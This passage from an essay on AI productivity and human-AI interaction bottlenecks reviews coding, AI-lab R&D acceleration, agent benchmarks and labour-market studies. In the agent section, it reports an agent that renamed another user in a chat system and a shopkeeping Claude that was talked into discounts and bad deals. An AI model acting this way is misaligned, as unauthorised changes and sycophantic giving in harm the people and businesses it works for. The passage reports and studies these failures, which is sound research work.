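If both start at 1 and AI doubles *X*, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies *X* by ten, output rises by 26%, and any further increase in *X*, however large, adds only a fraction of a percent. Equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows why seventeen times as much code could lead to so few extra releases.

The formula holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who saves hours on writing code can spend some of them on reviewing it. Demirer and colleagues also derived the 0.25 from the same decline it is used to explain, so it describes the pattern without independently confirming the cause. Finally, releases vary in size, so a team that puts twice as many improvements into each version may have doubled its useful output without releasing more often.

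The fall from 17.3 to 3.9 happens before any review. It may mean that AI writes longer code for the same job. If so, most of those lines were not extra output.

### Reviewing, deciding, coordinating and finding users

Besides review, at least three other things could hold back finished software, and only some of them involve communication between people and machines.

Brooks thought that deciding what to build was the hardest part of making software. This limit best fits the claim about interaction, but neither study measured it. GitHub doesn't record meetings in which customers change their minds, or weeks in which a team has plenty of coding capacity but no agreed plan. The company's managers gained the most from AI. Their output rose by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for the ordinary ranks of engineer. He et al. suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more.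 Managers may also have spent less time finding out what to build, because many of them decided it, but their low starting output could produce the same percentage increase.

Coordination among developers may also hold back software progress. When everyone changes the program more often, their changes conflict more often and people have more to keep up with. But much of this coordination is communication between colleagues, which would slow a team down even if its AI tools understood every instruction.

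Demand is a separate limit on software progress, because writing apps faster doesn't give people more time to use them. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply at Apple, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether these apps were poor or whether users had not found them.

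Marketplaces also leave out software that firms make for their own use. If AI has made custom programs like the payroll software in Brooks's example affordable again, a firm could benefit a great deal from one with forty users.

The two studies are therefore good evidence that human work limits delivery once code is easy to produce. They give weaker support to the claim that interaction is the bottleneck, because their records don't show how much of that work consists of explaining things to a machine or checking that it understood.

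### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies have the strongest models and strong reasons to use them, so old tools are unlikely to explain the limits that remain there. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

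People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is the closest measure of interaction in OpenAI's data, but the company does not give separate figures for different kinds of intervention. A researcher might correct a mistake, supply a fact she had forgotten to mention, or change her mind after seeing a first result. Another program judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome, which may well have included many of the vaguest requests.

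People also continued to decide what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share is a poor measure of importance, since a three-word instruction like "stop this run" may save a month of computing, but OpenAI confirms that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The agents reduced researchers' need to ask colleagues for technical help. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in the main internal channel for technical help also declined. A researcher with a broken experiment can show an agent the code and the error message, which give it most of the context it needs.

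Anthropic's index of how closely people have to direct its models runs from 0 to 5, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% was at level 3 or above. None of it was at level 5, where the AI works without a person involved.

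The index is directly relevant to interaction because people explain less at level 4 than at level 3. Part of the improvement may come from better access, since Anthropic's agents work with years of written discussions and code that show how the company does things. The measurement is also rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself warned about using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

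METR, an outside organisation, has since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. Most of that share came from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own.

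METR's estimate that the pace of progress doubled is some evidence that slow communication between researchers and their tools does not tightly limit AI development, but it concerns well-specified tasks that are easy to check. Somebody has already removed the need for interaction from these tasks, so models could improve at them twice as fast without getting any better at finding out what a person wants.

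METR's report also shows a large gap between individual and company-wide productivity gains. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken at face value, a twelvefold gain in part of the work and a twofold gain overall would imply, by Amdahl's law, that the faster part originally took up about 55% of the working time. The other 45% might include deciding, reviewing, or waiting for a training run to finish.

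The twelvefold figure is probably wrong. It came from informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. In METR's own first trial, programmers thought they were faster when they were slower.

The limits on further acceleration are less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic, which called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw none that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

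Readers can't check the reasoning, either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of particular bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

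### Agents with whole jobs

Researchers have also given agents complete jobs and recorded what went wrong. The results are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the failures still help distinguish social difficulties from technical ones.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and small games. Each project came with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a human professional delivered. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved poor quality, and over a third involved incomplete work. Some delivered files were damaged or wouldn't open.

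These failures were almost entirely technical because the researchers had excluded projects that required dealing with the client, and the agent worked from a finished brief. If anything, the result counts against the idea that interaction was the main thing agents lacked in 2025, since they failed even when the test didn't require it.

*TheAgentCompany*, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a small software firm with internal websites, a chat system and 175 tasks, and LLMs play the other employees. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and a later one completed about 30%. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. This seems to support the view that ordinary office competence is harder to build than expertise, but developers had put far more effort into training models to program, which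 could also explain the difference.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It lost money. Here are some of the recorded failures from the two projects that involved other people:

| What the agent did | Project | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
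| Got stuck on a pop-up window that it only had to close | *TheAgentCompany* | Technical |
| Asked a colleague whom to meet next, was given a name, and then ended the task without contacting her | *TheAgentCompany* | Social |
| Couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so renamed another user | *TheAgentCompany* | Mixed |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | *Project Vend* | Technical |
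| Gave discounts to customers who talked it into them | *Project Vend* | Social |
| Let pass an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15 | *Project Vend* | Mixed |

In the most instructive cases, a model interpreted a person correctly but failed to use that interpretation. Claude correctly interpreted the customer's offer of $100 and told him it would keep the request in mind, but did not act on it. Llama correctly identified what the shopper believed but mispredicted what she would do.

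In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, including a system for keeping customer records, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Much of this improvement came from procedures that would help any inexperienced shopkeeper. Customers could still talk the models into bad decisions, and one model nearly agreed to a contract for the future delivery of onions, a kind of trade that American law has banned since 1958.

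As a shopkeeper, Claude had little trouble with the conversation, but it was too eager to please the person it was talking to and gave in too easily. This weakness is different from failing to understand customers.

### Help for support staff

Customer support is conversational work, so LLMs should have been of little use there if dealing with people were a general weakness of theirs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sold business software. A tool based on GPT-3 suggested replies during written conversations, and workers could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not have it yet, much as He and colleagues did with developers.

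Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled workers gained most, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. Customers were also more polite to workers who had the tool and asked for a manager less often.

The result seems to conflict with Bean and colleagues' experiment, in which people did no better at choosing medical care with an LLM than without one. But the support worker, who stood between the model and the customer, could ask what the customer had already tried and knew enough about the product to reject a bad suggestion. People in the medical experiment had to decide what to tell the model and judge its suggestions without any training.

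The tool also got around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Its makers trained it on past conversations and their outcomes, so it could pick up how the best workers handled a problem even if they had never explained it. The company had records of thousands of similar conversations and could tell whether a problem was resolved. Few other kinds of work that depend on interaction provide both kinds of information, and this was one company with a fairly narrow range of problems.

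### Social skill in the labour market

Economists had treated social skill as a human advantage well before LLMs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne named three barriers to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and *social intelligence*, which meant noticing others' reactions, negotiating, persuading, and caring for people. They judged, with help from machine-learning researchers, whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much of each skill an occupation required. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

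This forecast relied on experts' opinions about the machines of the time, so it can't be evidence that social skill is hard to automate. Talking to people also didn't by itself make a job safe in the forecast. Telemarketers were among the occupations most at risk, presumably because their calls followed a script.

Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring much mathematics but little social contact shrank by about 3 points. He also compared two generations of young workers and found that social skill made more difference to the later generation's employment and pay.

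Deming's explanation was that social skill reduces the time and effort people need to divide work. If a designer needs five hours to do her accounts and a colleague could do them in two, handing them over saves time only if the two of them spend less than three hours in total on explanations. People who explain and listen well can therefore hand over more of the work they are bad at.

The same reasoning applies when the colleague is an agent. If it does the accounts in two minutes, the designer spends nearly all the remaining time explaining and checking, so skill at both matters more. Deming's data can't test this, because they end in 2012 and cover people working with people.

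Since LLMs appeared, economists have revised the older list of barriers. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could now do some social tasks online, but expected face-to-face contact to keep its value. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that people are no longer better than AI at persuasion by text. An employer may still prefer a human negotiator whom the other side already knows and can hold responsible, even if AI is just as good with words.

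Social skill may also remain useful to people who direct AI agents. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of agents through a problem and also lead groups of other people. Those who were good at one were usually good at the other. How long that skill will earn higher pay depends partly on whether agents keep needing so much explanation.
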